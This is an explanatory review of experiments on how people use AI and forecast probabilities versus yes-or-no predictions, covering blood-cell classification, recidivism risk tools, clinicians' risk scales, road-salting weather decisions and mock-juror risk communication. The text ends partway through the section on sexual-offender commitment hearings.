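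A learner who sees "97% probability of being a Blast" learns little more about the cell than one who sees "Blast" and knows that the AI is usually right. A perfect model's percentages would all be 0% or 100%, which is equivalent to giving the true answers. Participants had already seen 100 true answers in training, and most still made judgments that were far too extreme. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* also cites earlier research which found that telling people the right answer after each judgment does not improve their calibration.

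The cautious percentages contained no more information about the cells, but they set an example of lower certainty, which suited novices who were right about 70% of the time. The recalibrated percentages showed a level of certainty that was justified by the AI's accuracy but not by the learners'. They did not measurably worsen the learners' calibration, perhaps because the learners' own judgments were already so extreme.

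After practice, the cautious group's calibration error was 0.041, close to the 0.036 of the AI percentages they had seen. But the AI was too cautious for its accuracy, while the learners were still too extreme for theirs. Because the errors were in opposite directions, their similar size does not mean that the learners had copied the AI's judgments.

### General caution, not knowledge of particular cells

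The learners may have improved by learning which cells are hard to classify and becoming less certain about those, or by becoming less certain about everything. Resolution can help distinguish these possibilities, but it reduces a set of answers to one number and can hide differences that matter for decisions.

The paper's supplement gives an example of two perfectly calibrated sets of answers, which we can imagine coming from two learners, Carla and Dev. Carla answers 50% for two thirds of the cells, 0% for a sixth and 100% for a sixth. Dev answers 21% for half of the cells and 79% for the other half. Both sets have a resolution of 0.083, but Carla's answers lead to better decisions when the action threshold is 25%, and Dev's do when it is 50%.

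The researchers therefore used Blackwell's idea of informativeness to compare the full range of answers before and after practice. They first replaced each answer with the actual chance it implied, according to the fitted curve. For example, if a learner answers 90% for every cell that looks like a blast to him and is right about 70% of them, his 90% is replaced with about 70%. This step removes any change that applies equally to all cells.

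- If he becomes more cautious in general, he answers 70% for all of these cells. His old and new answers both imply a 70% chance, so the comparison shows no gain.
- If he learns which cells are hard, he might answer 90% for the clear half and 50% for the rest, and be right at those rates. The implied chances are now 90% and 50% instead of 70% throughout. They have the same average but are more spread out, which makes them more informative in Blackwell's sense.

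The implied chances became very slightly more spread out in all three groups, with no obvious difference between them. The labels didn't show which cells were hard, so if people had learned this from the percentages, the spread should have grown more in both percentage groups than in the label group. The cautious group probably learned mostly a general level of caution.

The evidence for this is inconclusive. The researchers preregistered their analyses of calibration, resolution and accuracy, but not this comparison, which they made by looking at graphs without a statistical test. Resolution also rose by 0.010 in the cautious group, and the range for its advantage over the recalibrated group is −0.001 to 0.017, so a small gain in discrimination is still possible.

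*As Confidence Aligns* supports the idea that people absorb an AI's general level of confidence. In that experiment, 270 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%, while people on their own were right about 64% of the time. Their average confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it in the final 40 cases, although their accuracy did not change.

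This was harmful for most of them. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence took them further from their true accuracy. The paper suggests giving overconfident people an AI that expresses less confidence, which is close to what the cautious percentages did for the novices judging blood cells. However, everyone in the income experiment saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment had no comparison group to show how far people's confidence would have shifted without seeing it.

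Feedback weakened the effect. Among participants who learned after each case whether they had been right, average confidence in the final stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. The blood-cell test gave no feedback, so it doesn't show whether the new caution would last if learners received feedback.

### How far the result extends

The participants were novices doing one visual task with predictions from one model at one level of accuracy. They practiced on only 100 cells and took the test in the same session. Nobody knows whether the improvement would last until the next day or carry over to a different kind of judgment. A specialist who is right 95% of the time and already well calibrated might become underconfident after seeing the same cautious percentages.

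If learners picked up general caution, they may not have needed the detailed percentages. An AI that displayed "75% probability of being a Blast" for every cell it classified as a blast, and 25% for every other cell, would also show them moderate certainty, but with only two levels. If people learned as much from that display, the number of levels would not explain the benefit. The study had no group that saw such a display, and none that received only a warning that novices tend to be too certain.

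*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that adding a confidence level improves later accuracy. It reanalysed data on diagnostic training that Cabitza and Vicente had collected from 221 people. When they later worked unaided, those who had practised with AI advice alone were right in 65.3% of cases, compared with 65.5% for those given advice and a confidence level and 66.3% for those given feedback after each case.

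On 30 cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic rule, people who had received feedback were correct 56% of the time, compared with 48% for those given advice alone and 46% for those given advice with confidence. But the right answer in all 30 cases was "yes", so they may only have become more inclined to say yes. The original researchers also assigned people to groups by month of birth, which is not strictly random. These results concern accuracy, so they do not contradict the finding that calibration improved among the people who judged blood cells.

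The blood-cell experiment also did not measure how well people decide with the AI present. During practice, learners saw the AI's prediction only after answering and could not revise their answer. The best display for learning may be a poor one for live decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that exaggerating the AI's confidence helped people making live decisions. The cautious percentages would also mislead a doctor who took them literally. The blood-cell researchers therefore recommend keeping the calibrated probability available and telling users when a display has been altered for teaching.

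## Recidivism forecasts when people must answer in percentages

People's answers about risk depend partly on the response scale. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 people for both a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction about the same criminal offenders. The two answers often conflicted. When participants put the chance of re-arrest below 50%, they still predicted re-arrest 26% of the time. In older experiments, forensic clinicians gave much lower percentages when the scale had more options at its low end, although they ranked the patients in the same order.

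### Two questions about each offender

The offenders came from the records of the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing. Police had rearrested 42% of them within three years of their release from prison or the start of community supervision. The researchers trained a risk tool on these records using a form of logistic regression. Its percentages were well calibrated. About 70% of the time, it ranked an offender who was later rearrested above one who was not, which is typical of the tools American courts use. With a 50% cut-off, its predictions were right for 66% of offenders.

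The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each offender, they read a short paragraph with demographic details, the current charge and the criminal history. The tool used the same information plus a few more details about past arrests. Participants then estimated the likelihood of rearrest on a slider from 0 to 100%, in steps of 1%, and answered yes or no when asked whether they thought the offender was rearrested.

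Each participant judged 40 offenders. For the first 14, they worked without the tool and learned the outcome each time. For the next 25, they saw the tool's percentage but no outcomes. About half of the participants saw the percentage alongside the offender's description. The others gave provisional answers to both questions, then saw the percentage and could revise. Nobody saw a yes-or-no prediction from the tool, so the experiment did not test which display is better.

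Participants could earn a bonus of up to $5, based on the accuracy of their yes-or-no answers for 12 of the 25 offenders and the Brier score of their percentages for the other 13. To earn as much as possible from the yes-or-no answers, they had to predict re-arrest whenever they thought it more likely than not.

### Predicting re-arrest at a 40% risk

Only 172 of the 531 participants always followed that rule. The table shows how often people predicted re-arrest at estimates close to 50%.

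| Participant's own estimate | Predicted re-arrest |
| --- | --- |
| 40–49% | 44% |
| Exactly 50% | 76% |
| 51–60% | 91% |

The opposite mismatch was less common. People answered "no" 9% of the time when their estimates were above 50%. Overall, they predicted re-arrest for 59% of offenders, twice as often as the tool did with a 50% cut-off, although their average estimate (50%) was only 8 points higher than the tool's.

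Most participants had no fixed threshold for saying yes, so their answers are hard to explain by a belief that missing a re-arrest is worse than wrongly predicting one. That belief would lower a person's threshold but keep it the same for every offender. For example, someone who considers a miss one and a half times as bad as a wrong prediction of re-arrest has an action threshold of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and would sensibly say yes at 45%, even though the bonus did not reward it.

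Poor numeracy and haste probably contributed too. Half of the assessments took 10 seconds or less, and mismatches were more common among the fastest ones but also occurred among slower ones. The participants were also the more careful workers, having passed a check on whether they were reading the descriptions, which about 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed.

An answer of exactly 50% is especially hard to interpret, because it can mean "I don't know" as well as "equally likely". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that Dutch survey respondents, especially those with low numeracy, gave this answer less often on a visual scale than when they had to supply a number themselves. But a visual scale does not remove every problem, since Fogliato's participants already had one.

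These mismatches matter because researchers who collect only percentages often convert them to yes-or-no predictions using a 50% cutoff. Fogliato and colleagues could compare the converted predictions with people's actual yes-or-no answers. They excluded estimates of exactly 50%.

| | Actual yes or no | Converted from the percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| False alarms, as a share of offenders with no re-arrest | 49.2% | 40.8% |
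| Misses, as a share of offenders with a re-arrest | 32.0% | 40.4% |

The difference in accuracy was not significant at the researchers' strict 0.001 level, but the balance of errors differed. From the percentages alone, people would seem about equally prone to misses and false alarms, but when they answered yes or no, they leaned heavily towards predicting re-arrest.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) still uses the conversion, counting a diagnostic probability above 50% from any of its 227 radiologists as a positive diagnosis. This is a reasonable way to measure agreement with a panel of experts whose probabilities were converted the same way. But it is a poor guide to what the radiologists would do, since a doctor who sees a 30% chance of a serious disease may well order another test. The conversion is easier to defend in the fact-checking experiment, where people's pay depended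 on which side of 50% they put the slider.

Predicting whether someone will be re-arrested is different from deciding their punishment, because judges also weigh how serious the crime was. Among the Pennsylvania offenders charged with drug crimes, judges had imprisoned 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the re-arrest rates were almost the same (47% and 45%). An experiment on predictions therefore can't show how a risk tool would change sentences.

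### The tool moved percentages more than yes-or-no answers

Participants who gave provisional answers moved their percentages an average of 37% of the way towards the tool's, which reduced the average gap from 18.8 percentage points to 13.3. They changed their yes-or-no answers for only 10% of offenders. The share of these answers that matched the tool's prediction, with a 50% cut-off, rose from 61.7% to 65.4%.

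If every change had been towards the tool's prediction, agreement would have risen by 10 points instead of 4, so about a third of the changes must have gone the other way. For example, someone might first estimate a 25% risk and answer "no", then see the tool's estimate of 45%, raise their own to 40% and switch to "yes". Their percentage is now much closer to the tool's, but their "yes" conflicts with the "no" that a 50% cut-off would give for the tool's 45%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people might have switched differently if they had also seen the tool's yes or no.

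A researcher who recorded only percentages would conclude that the tool had considerable influence, but yes-or-no answers alone would suggest that people mostly ignored it. Participants also reported revising their percentages more often (for 59% of offenders) than their yes-or-no answers (34%).

The tool's benefit was also mainly in the percentages. After seeing the tool's estimate, people ranked offenders who were later rearrested above those who weren't in 62.9% of comparisons, up from 60.1%. The accuracy of their yes-or-no answers rose from 56.7% to 57.6%, which was not statistically significant.

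Even with the tool, participants did about as well as someone who always answered "no", who would have been right 58% of the time. The tool alone was right 66.3% of the time. Part of this gap arose because people predicted re-arrest too often. When the researchers lowered the tool's cut-off until it predicted re-arrest as often as people did, it was right about 63% of the time, judging from the error rates they report. The larger part of the gap, about 5 of the 9 points, therefore arose because people were worse at distinguishing offenders who would be re-arrested from those who would not.

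People who gave provisional answers before seeing the tool's percentage ended up closer to it than people who saw it immediately. Their final estimates differed from the tool's by 13.3 points on average, compared with 16.1 points for the other group. The researchers had expected the reverse because of *anchoring*, in which people stay close to a number they see at the start. People may have accepted the tool's estimate more readily once they had recorded their own. In their yes-or-no answers, however, both groups disagreed with the tool about 34.6% of offenders.

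### Why the scores on the two tasks are not comparable

In their reanalysis of these data, Guo and colleagues conclude that people are better at the probability task than at the yes-or-no task. They score both tasks as 1 minus the Brier score, counting a yes as 100% and a no as 0%. A yes-or-no answer therefore scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the average score is simply accuracy. A percentage can earn partial credit, and this makes high scores easy to get. With a re-arrest rate of 42%, someone who knows nothing about the individual offenders would get these averages:

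- 0.58 by always answering "no"
- 0.75 by always answering 50%
- about 0.76 by always answering 42%

The same is true of someone who knows that the chance of re-arrest is p, where p is at least 50%. Their best yes-or-no answer is "yes", which scores p on average. If they answer with the percentage p, they score 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is higher by (1 − p)². At a 60% chance, for example, the scores are 0.60 and 0.76. The person knows the same thing in both cases, so a higher raw score on the probability task is not evidence of better judgment.

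Comparing people with a benchmark for the same task avoids this problem. In this reanalysis, the rational benchmark is a decision maker who sees both a person's own answer and the tool's, and for each offender chooses the one with the better expected score.

This benchmark suits yes-or-no answers better than percentages, because it must use either the person's forecast or the tool's and cannot combine them. Suppose the person says 30%, the tool says 60%, and police rearrest 45% of such offenders. An answer of 45% would score higher on average than either forecast, so people who average the two sensibly could in principle beat the benchmark. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit tasks with continuous answers.

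The main estimate of the benchmark may also be too high. Nearly all the cases are unique, so relying on their actual outcomes in effect assumes that a rational person could have known those outcomes in advance. The researchers repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, and their conclusion about the two tasks stayed the same.

Comparing scores with and without the tool within each task is more informative. With the tool, people scored higher on the probability task but about the same on the yes-or-no task. The scoring formula can't explain this, since each task is scored the same way with or without the tool. Together with the ranking results, this pattern suggests that the tool slightly improved people's estimates and that most of the improvement disappeared when they turned those estimates into a yes or no.

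Guo and colleagues also report that people who gave provisional answers first followed the tool at a rate closer to the ideal, although they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. But the appendix, which uses the grouped cases, gives the opposite result for how close people came to the ideal rate, so it is unclear whether asking for a provisional answer helps.

### Clinicians gave lower percentages on a finer scale

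A percentage answer can preserve information even when the number itself is unreliable. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read summaries of real patients in mental hospitals and judge how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. The clinicians gave lower probabilities when the response scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities.

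The researchers tried teaching clinicians how to make this kind of judgment and asking for frequencies (how many out of 100 similar patients would harm someone) instead of probabilities, but neither removed the effect. Frequency scales produced lower estimates on average than probability scales. Yet for the same stated likelihood, clinicians rated a patient as a higher risk when they had expressed that likelihood as a frequency, perhaps because frequencies bring to mind more frightening images.

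The researchers sent the questionnaire to all 1,487 members of a professional academy and received 409 replies (28%). *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998* (Slovic and Monahan, 2013) archives data from three surveys with response rates of 28%, 43% and 47%, so the 409 replies appear to come from only one of them. Low response rates make the average estimates less representative of the profession, but they matter less when comparing scales, provided that similar people returned each version of the questionnaire.

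An earlier paper by Slovic and Monahan, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1995), gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. They asked 137 forensic clinicians, with an average of 12 years of practice, to judge eight invented patients. Seventy used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. The other 67 used a scale with 13 options, six of which were 10% or lower, and the highest was "more than 40%".

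On the scale with even steps, 20% of answers were 10% or lower. On the one with a finer low end, 49% were. The average estimate fell from 41% to 19%. (The second average depends on how the researchers treated the top option, which they counted as 70%.)

The clinicians also said whether they considered each patient dangerous, yes or no. They called about a third of the patients dangerous with either version of the scale. The table shows four of the eight patients.

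| Patient | Average estimate, even steps | Average estimate, finer low end | Called dangerous, even steps | Called dangerous, finer low end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 39% | 15% | 23% | 29% |
| 4 | 52% | 27% | 44% | 55% |
| 5 | 63% | 38% | 69% | 74% |

All eight patients ranked in the same order on both scales, and the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.99. The paper suggests that clinicians treated the options as steps on a rating scale, from 1 to 11 or 1 to 13, and paid little attention to the actual numbers. Windschitl, a psychologist, describes a related problem, in which people use a probability scale to express how much a hazard concerns them. They may then choose 60% for an outcome they think is unlikely but serious.

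### What a percentage preserves and what it does not

A clinician whose estimates match the averages in the table might call only Patient 5 dangerous. If she could answer only yes or no, she would say "no" for both Patient 1 and Patient 8, and a hospital reading her answers could not tell the two apart. If she answered in percentages, the hospital would learn that she thinks Patient 8 is a much higher risk, whichever scale she used. Her estimates would be 15% for Patient 1 and 39% for Patient 8 on one scale, and 3% and 15% on the other.

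If the hospital offers extra follow-up visits to every patient with a risk above 20%, Patient 8 gets them when the form has even steps (an answer of 39%) but not when it has a finer low end (15%). An answer of 15% is ambiguous by itself, since it could refer to Patient 1 on one form or Patient 8 on the other.

The hospital can correct this if it always uses the same form and tracks what happens to patients after discharge. If 12% of patients like Patient 8 go on to harm someone, the hospital can read 39% on the first form, or 15% on the second, as a 12% risk. The blood-cell researchers did something similar when they replaced learners' answers with the chances those answers implied. This kind of correction can't recover the difference between Patients 1 and 8 if the answer for both is "no".

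(Many clinicians' yes-or-no answers do contain this information when someone adds them up, since 23% called Patient 8 dangerous and none called Patient 1 dangerous. But a court or hospital usually hears from only one or two.)

In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan argue against preferring the label "dangerous" to percentages, even though the label was more stable. They argue that a rational decision has to depend on how likely violence is, and that it should matter whether Patient 4's risk is 27% or 52%. They propose basing the percentages on statistical studies of which patients become violent, as a calibrated risk tool does.

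### Few AI experiments vary the response scale

A tool's percentage might make people's own percentages less sensitive to the design of the scale, because it gives them a number to start from. Fogliato's participants moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the tool's, so the effect of the scale might shrink without disappearing. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different response scales while they use AI, and very few experiments seem to have done so.

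Newer experiments usually vary the AI and give everyone the same response scale. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), all participants judged which colour was more common in a field of dots and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, with help from one of five AI assistants. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, everyone typed a percentage. Radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022) saw both the AI's percentage and a flag with a 60% cut-off for each possible finding in an X-ray, and all gave their own likelihoods in steps of 10%.

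Fogliato's experiment did not vary the scale between people either. Everyone answered both questions about every offender, so thinking about the percentage may have affected the yes-or-no answer, or the reverse. A stronger design would split participants into four equal groups, one for each combination of signal shown (percentage or yes-or-no) and answer required (percentage or yes-or-no). It could also show whether a yes-or-no signal, like the one that helped the loan specialists, works only when people must give a yes-or-no answer.

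## Weather decisions with a probability or a single forecast

The loan and fact-checking experiments rewarded all correct answers equally, so the action threshold was 50%. Weather researchers have long studied decisions in which one error is much worse than the other. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They made better decisions when they saw a temperature forecast with the chance of freezing than when they saw the temperature forecast alone. A recommendation to salt or not, based on the correct cut-off, helped much less. However, students who saw the chance of freezing often failed to salt when it was low but still high enough to justify the cost.

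### The road-salting task

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments in full. In the first, 304 students at the University of Washington each played through 120 winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, then chose whether to spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt or spend nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing (32°F) or below. They then saw the actual temperature.

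Some students saw only the expected temperature, such as 35°F. The others saw the same temperature with one of three additions:

- a percentage, such as a 20% chance of freezing
- a frequency, such as freezing on 20 out of 100 days like this
- advice to salt or not to salt, from software that took the costs and the uncertainty into account

A false alarm (salting on a night that stays above freezing) wastes $1,000, and a miss costs $5,000 more than salting would have. Salting is therefore the better choice when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/(1,000 + 5,000), or about 17%. At a 20% chance, leaving the roads unsalted has an expected cost of 0.20 × $6,000 = $1,200, which is more than the $1,000 cost of salting. At 10%, the expected cost is only $600, so it is better not to salt. The software used the 17% threshold, so students who always followed its advice would have made the choice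 with the lower expected cost every night.

LeClerc took real forecasts for two cities in Washington State and generated the actual temperatures at random to match the stated chances, so the percentages were calibrated. For half of the nights, the actual temperatures varied twice as much around the forecast, which raised the average error from 3.3°F to 6.5°F. The average chance of freezing rose from 25% to 36%, but the expected temperatures stayed the same, so the forecast temperature alone did not show the higher risk.

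### Better decisions, but no better than salting every night

LeClerc scored decisions by their expected cost, so luck did not affect the results. Salting counted as $1,000, and not salting as $6,000 times the chance of freezing. The table shows how much more the students' decisions cost per night than the best possible decisions. It covers the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

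| What students saw | Extra cost, accurate forecasts | Extra cost, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Students did significantly better with the percentage or the frequency than with the temperature alone. The frequency's advantage over the advice was barely significant (p = 0.05), and the percentage's was not significant. The advice did not significantly improve on the temperature alone, because students abandoned it after about three nights on average.

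The format made no significant difference to the decisions of the other 134 students, who saw the less accurate forecasts first. The benefit therefore seems to depend on people's early experience with the forecasts.

Students also did poorly in absolute terms. With accurate forecasts, the best possible decisions cost $924 per night on average, and the percentage group's decisions cost about $1,015. That group would have done slightly better by salting every night. The payment rule may have encouraged students to gamble. They earned $1 for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the balance left after salting every night. Salting every night therefore earned them nothing, and a student who had already fallen below $24,000 could not lose any more real money.

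### Too little salt at low probabilities

Students who saw a percentage rarely wasted salt, but they often failed to apply it when the chance of freezing was just above the threshold.

| What students saw | Salted at 10–16%, a mistake | Did not salt at 17–23%, a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature only | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and advice | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature and percentage | 10% | 65% |
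| Temperature and frequency | 21% | 54% |

Few students described a definite cut-off for the chance of freezing. Those who did put it at 31% on average if they had seen percentages, and at 27 days out of 100 if they had seen frequencies. Of the 155 students in these two groups, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

The percentage group could make so many of these mistakes and still do relatively well because each one cost little on average. At a 20% chance of freezing, not salting costs an average of only $200 more than salting, compared with $1,400 more at a 40% chance. Across all nights above the threshold, students who saw a percentage or a frequency salted more often than the others (77% of the time compared with 70%).

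A second experiment, with 169 students, tested whether explaining the advice would lower their expected costs. One group read the arithmetic behind the 17% threshold. Another read that the advice would pay off in the long run even though it would often seem wrong on a particular night. Neither group's expected costs were significantly lower than those of students who saw only the temperature. Advice did reduce mistakes close to the threshold, from 41% of decisions to about 35%.

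A third experiment, with 178 students, combined advice with a percentage or a frequency. Decisions cost $1,034 per night with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with the temperature alone. LeClerc concludes that the combination keeps the benefits of both. However, students given the advice and percentage still failed to salt on 60% of nights in the 17–23% range. No group saw the percentage without the advice, so it is unclear how much the advice contributed. None of the three experiments gave students both the percentage and the 17% threshold, which would have let them compare the two numbers.

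### One warning for people with different costs

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) used an earlier version of the task in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information in Weather Forecasts*. Players paid 1,000 tokens to salt the roads. If they left the roads untreated on a freezing night, they paid a penalty of between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week. The table shows four of the seven days.

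| Night | Penalty | Action threshold | Expected cost of not salting at a 30% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wednesday | 10,000 | 10% | 3,000 |
| Thursday | 6,000 | 17% | 1,800 |
| Friday | 4,000 | 25% | 1,200 |
| Saturday | 2,000 | 50% | 600 |

Now suppose these are four towns that all receive the same forecast on the same night, a 30% chance of freezing. The first three should salt and the fourth should not. A yes-or-no forecast with a 50% cut-off would give no warning, leaving the first town with an expected cost of 3,000 tokens when salting would have cost 1,000. A 10% cut-off would protect that town but make the fourth pay 1,000 tokens to avoid an expected cost of 600. Any single cut-off will be wrong for some of the towns on some nights, whereas a percentage lets each town apply its own threshold.

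A public forecast reaches millions of people whose costs the forecaster cannot know, so the forecaster cannot tailor a yes or no to each of them the way a bank can adjust its cut-off for each loan. LeClerc cites hurricane research in which some residents preferred to rely on their own tolerance for risk because they felt official warnings ignored their personal situations.

Roulston and colleagues tested 51 students at Pennsylvania State University, who each played three games of 30 nights. The first group saw the expected temperature and knew that forecasts were off by about 2°F on average. The second group also saw a margin of error in degrees for each night's forecast. The third group saw that margin and the percentage chance of freezing.

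| What students saw | Expected profit per game (tokens) |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature only | 14,180 |
| Temperature and margin | 15,590 |
| Temperature, margin and percentage | 15,840 |

The two groups that saw each night's margin of error made more profitable decisions and took less risk. Adding the percentage to the margin made no significant difference, and no group saw the percentage without the margin. The experiment is therefore good evidence for telling people how uncertain a forecast is, but not for any particular way of telling them.

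Students' actual profits were almost identical in the three groups, at 14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens. Everyone played with the same randomly generated temperatures, so a few lucky nights for people who took risks could raise a whole group's profits. Expected profit is a fairer measure because it excludes this luck.

### False alarms and trust

When misses are expensive, good advice produces many false alarms. At the 17% threshold for recommending salt, about five in six nights will stay above freezing. In the accurate half of the first salting experiment, the software recommended salt on 42 of 60 nights, but only 17 of those 42 nights froze. Students who saw 25 apparently needless recommendations may have concluded that the software was unreliable, even though its advice was the best available.

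One possible remedy is to warn people only at higher probabilities. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared this with adding a percentage to the advice. The study analysed the decisions of 354 students over 60 nights. The penalty was $5,000, which made the threshold 20%. The software's cut-off varied from 10% to 40%, and half of the groups that received advice also saw the chance of freezing.

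| Cut-off for advice | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students without advice or a percentage averaged $1,084. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% saved $16 per night, which was not statistically significant. Adding the percentage at the 20% cut-off saved a statistically significant $59 and made students more likely to follow the advice. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

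A percentage may protect trust because it makes an unwanted outcome look less like an error. If the software recommends salting and the night stays mild, the recommendation seems wrong, but if the forecast gave a 25% chance of freezing, a mild night was the more likely outcome.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the first salting experiment, students who saw percentages or frequencies trusted the forecasts more overall, but the drop in trust from doubling the forecast error was not significantly smaller for them than for other students. Among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the format had no significant effect on trust. They later rated the accurate forecasts 2.4 on average, compared with 2.9 among students who saw the accurate forecasts first.

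The clearest difference was in how often students salted. LeClerc compared 22 pairs of nights on which salting was the right choice at either level of error. When the error doubled, students who saw a percentage or a frequency salted more often (72% of the time, up from 64%), while the others salted less often (58%, down from 63%). Trust may not explain all of this difference, because the average chance of freezing also rose, from 27% to 38%, and only the students who saw a percentage or a frequency could see the increase.

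### What "a 30% chance of rain" refers to

People can understand the number in a forecast of a 30% chance of rain without knowing what it is a percentage of. *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (Research in Germany, 2020) reports a survey in which only a fifth of respondents knew that a 30% chance of rain in Berlin means rain on 30% of the days with that forecast. Many thought it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the day.

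This mistake can change a decision. Someone who thinks a 30% chance of rain means rain for 30% of the day is certain that it will rain. If they planned to cancel an outdoor wedding only if rain was more likely than not, they would cancel it, even though the day has a 70% chance of staying dry.

Survey questions may exaggerate how often people misunderstand a chance of rain. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018), point to an American survey that asked about the same kind of forecast twice with slightly different answer options. In one version 29% of people chose the correct answer and in the other 19% did, but only 7% were right both times. Juanchich and Sirota suspected that the correct answer, "30% of the days like tomorrow", sounds odd and is hard to picture. When they replaced it with an answer about the share of tomorrow's forecast simulations that include rain,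 more people chose correctly.

In a pilot study with 121 people, 29% thought the new wording referred to a share of forecasters, and only 60% connected it with simulations. Some people who chose the "correct" answer may therefore still have misunderstood the forecast.

The road-salting tasks avoided this ambiguity by defining the event as a temperature of 32°F or less that night. Describing a probability only in words can also cause confusion. In *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a literature review for Britain's Met Office, Mylne (2023) notes that the same person may take a "slight chance" to mean 1–5% for showers but 10–15% for a hurricane, and recommends putting a number beside the words.

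### The wider record

Most research supports giving people probabilities. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 327 studies from weather, health and other fields. Nearly all those that compared a probability with a single definite forecast found that the probability improved people's decisions, trust or understanding. The published version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities, and generally make better decisions with them, if forecasters present them well.

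The evidence is less independent than it may seem from the number of studies. Ripberger and colleagues cite 15 studies for the comparison with definite forecasts, and Joslyn is an author of at least eight of them. Mylne reaches the same conclusion but relies heavily on their review.

The weather experiments also make a different comparison from the loan experiment. A forecast of 35°F doesn't show how likely freezing is, so adding a percentage gives people information they need. In the loan experiment, the yes-or-no prediction used a 50% cut-off and already gave the specialists everything they needed. Its closest equivalent in the weather experiments is the software's advice, and the evidence that percentages work better than advice is much weaker than the evidence that they work better than a temperature alone.

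### From the weather to predictions about people

Advice with the correct cut-off may have worked better for loan specialists than for the students partly because the loan cut-off was higher. The predicted outcome usually follows a yes at a 50% cut-off, but most warnings at a 17% cut-off are false alarms. Many AI predictions about people use low cut-offs, such as the 3% for urgent cancer referrals. Yes-or-no alerts at these levels will produce many false alarms, and a percentage alone may look too small to act on.

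Loan officers also get slower and less complete feedback than the students did. The students saw the temperature after every decision, whether or not they had salted. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Loan officers therefore see few of the model's false alarms, so false alarms may be less likely to reduce their trust in it. But they also have little chance to learn from experience that a 30% risk really means 30%. The students' percentages were calibrated by design, and a loan officer would find it hard to notice if a model's were not.

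Percentages about people can be as ambiguous as rain forecasts. "63% likely to repay" could mean repaying on time or eventually, and a careless reader might think the applicant will repay 63% of the loan. The software should define the outcome and the period as precisely as the salting task defined a freezing night.

Finally, the students had almost no evidence of their own about the weather, so the salting experiments could not show whether a yes-or-no prediction corrects people's excessive trust in their own view, as it seemed to for the loan specialists. The experiments also could not show how well people combine a percentage with their own useful knowledge, as a road manager would have to after noticing that a bridge was already icing over.

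## Mock jurors and judges given recidivism rates or risk categories

Experts have long given courts statistical predictions about people, as numbers ("31% of men with this score reoffended") or as verbal categories ("high risk"). In *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018) compared the two formats in a simulated hearing on whether to confine a sexual offender. A higher risk led mock jurors to choose confinement more often when it was given in words, but not when it was given in numbers. Participants also overestimated risk, most of all when a high risk was given in words, so the verdicts based on words were not necessarily better.

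### A commitment hearing with four levels of risk

Twenty American states and the federal government allow courts to confine sexual offenders indefinitely after their prison sentences end. *‘He seems odd’* (2021), another experiment with mock jurors, explains how these civil commitment hearings work. A jury usually decides. To commit someone, it must find that the person has a history of sexual offending, a mental abnormality or personality disorder, difficulty controlling their sexual behaviour and, as a result, a likelihood of offending again. An estimated 6,500 people are confined under these laws.

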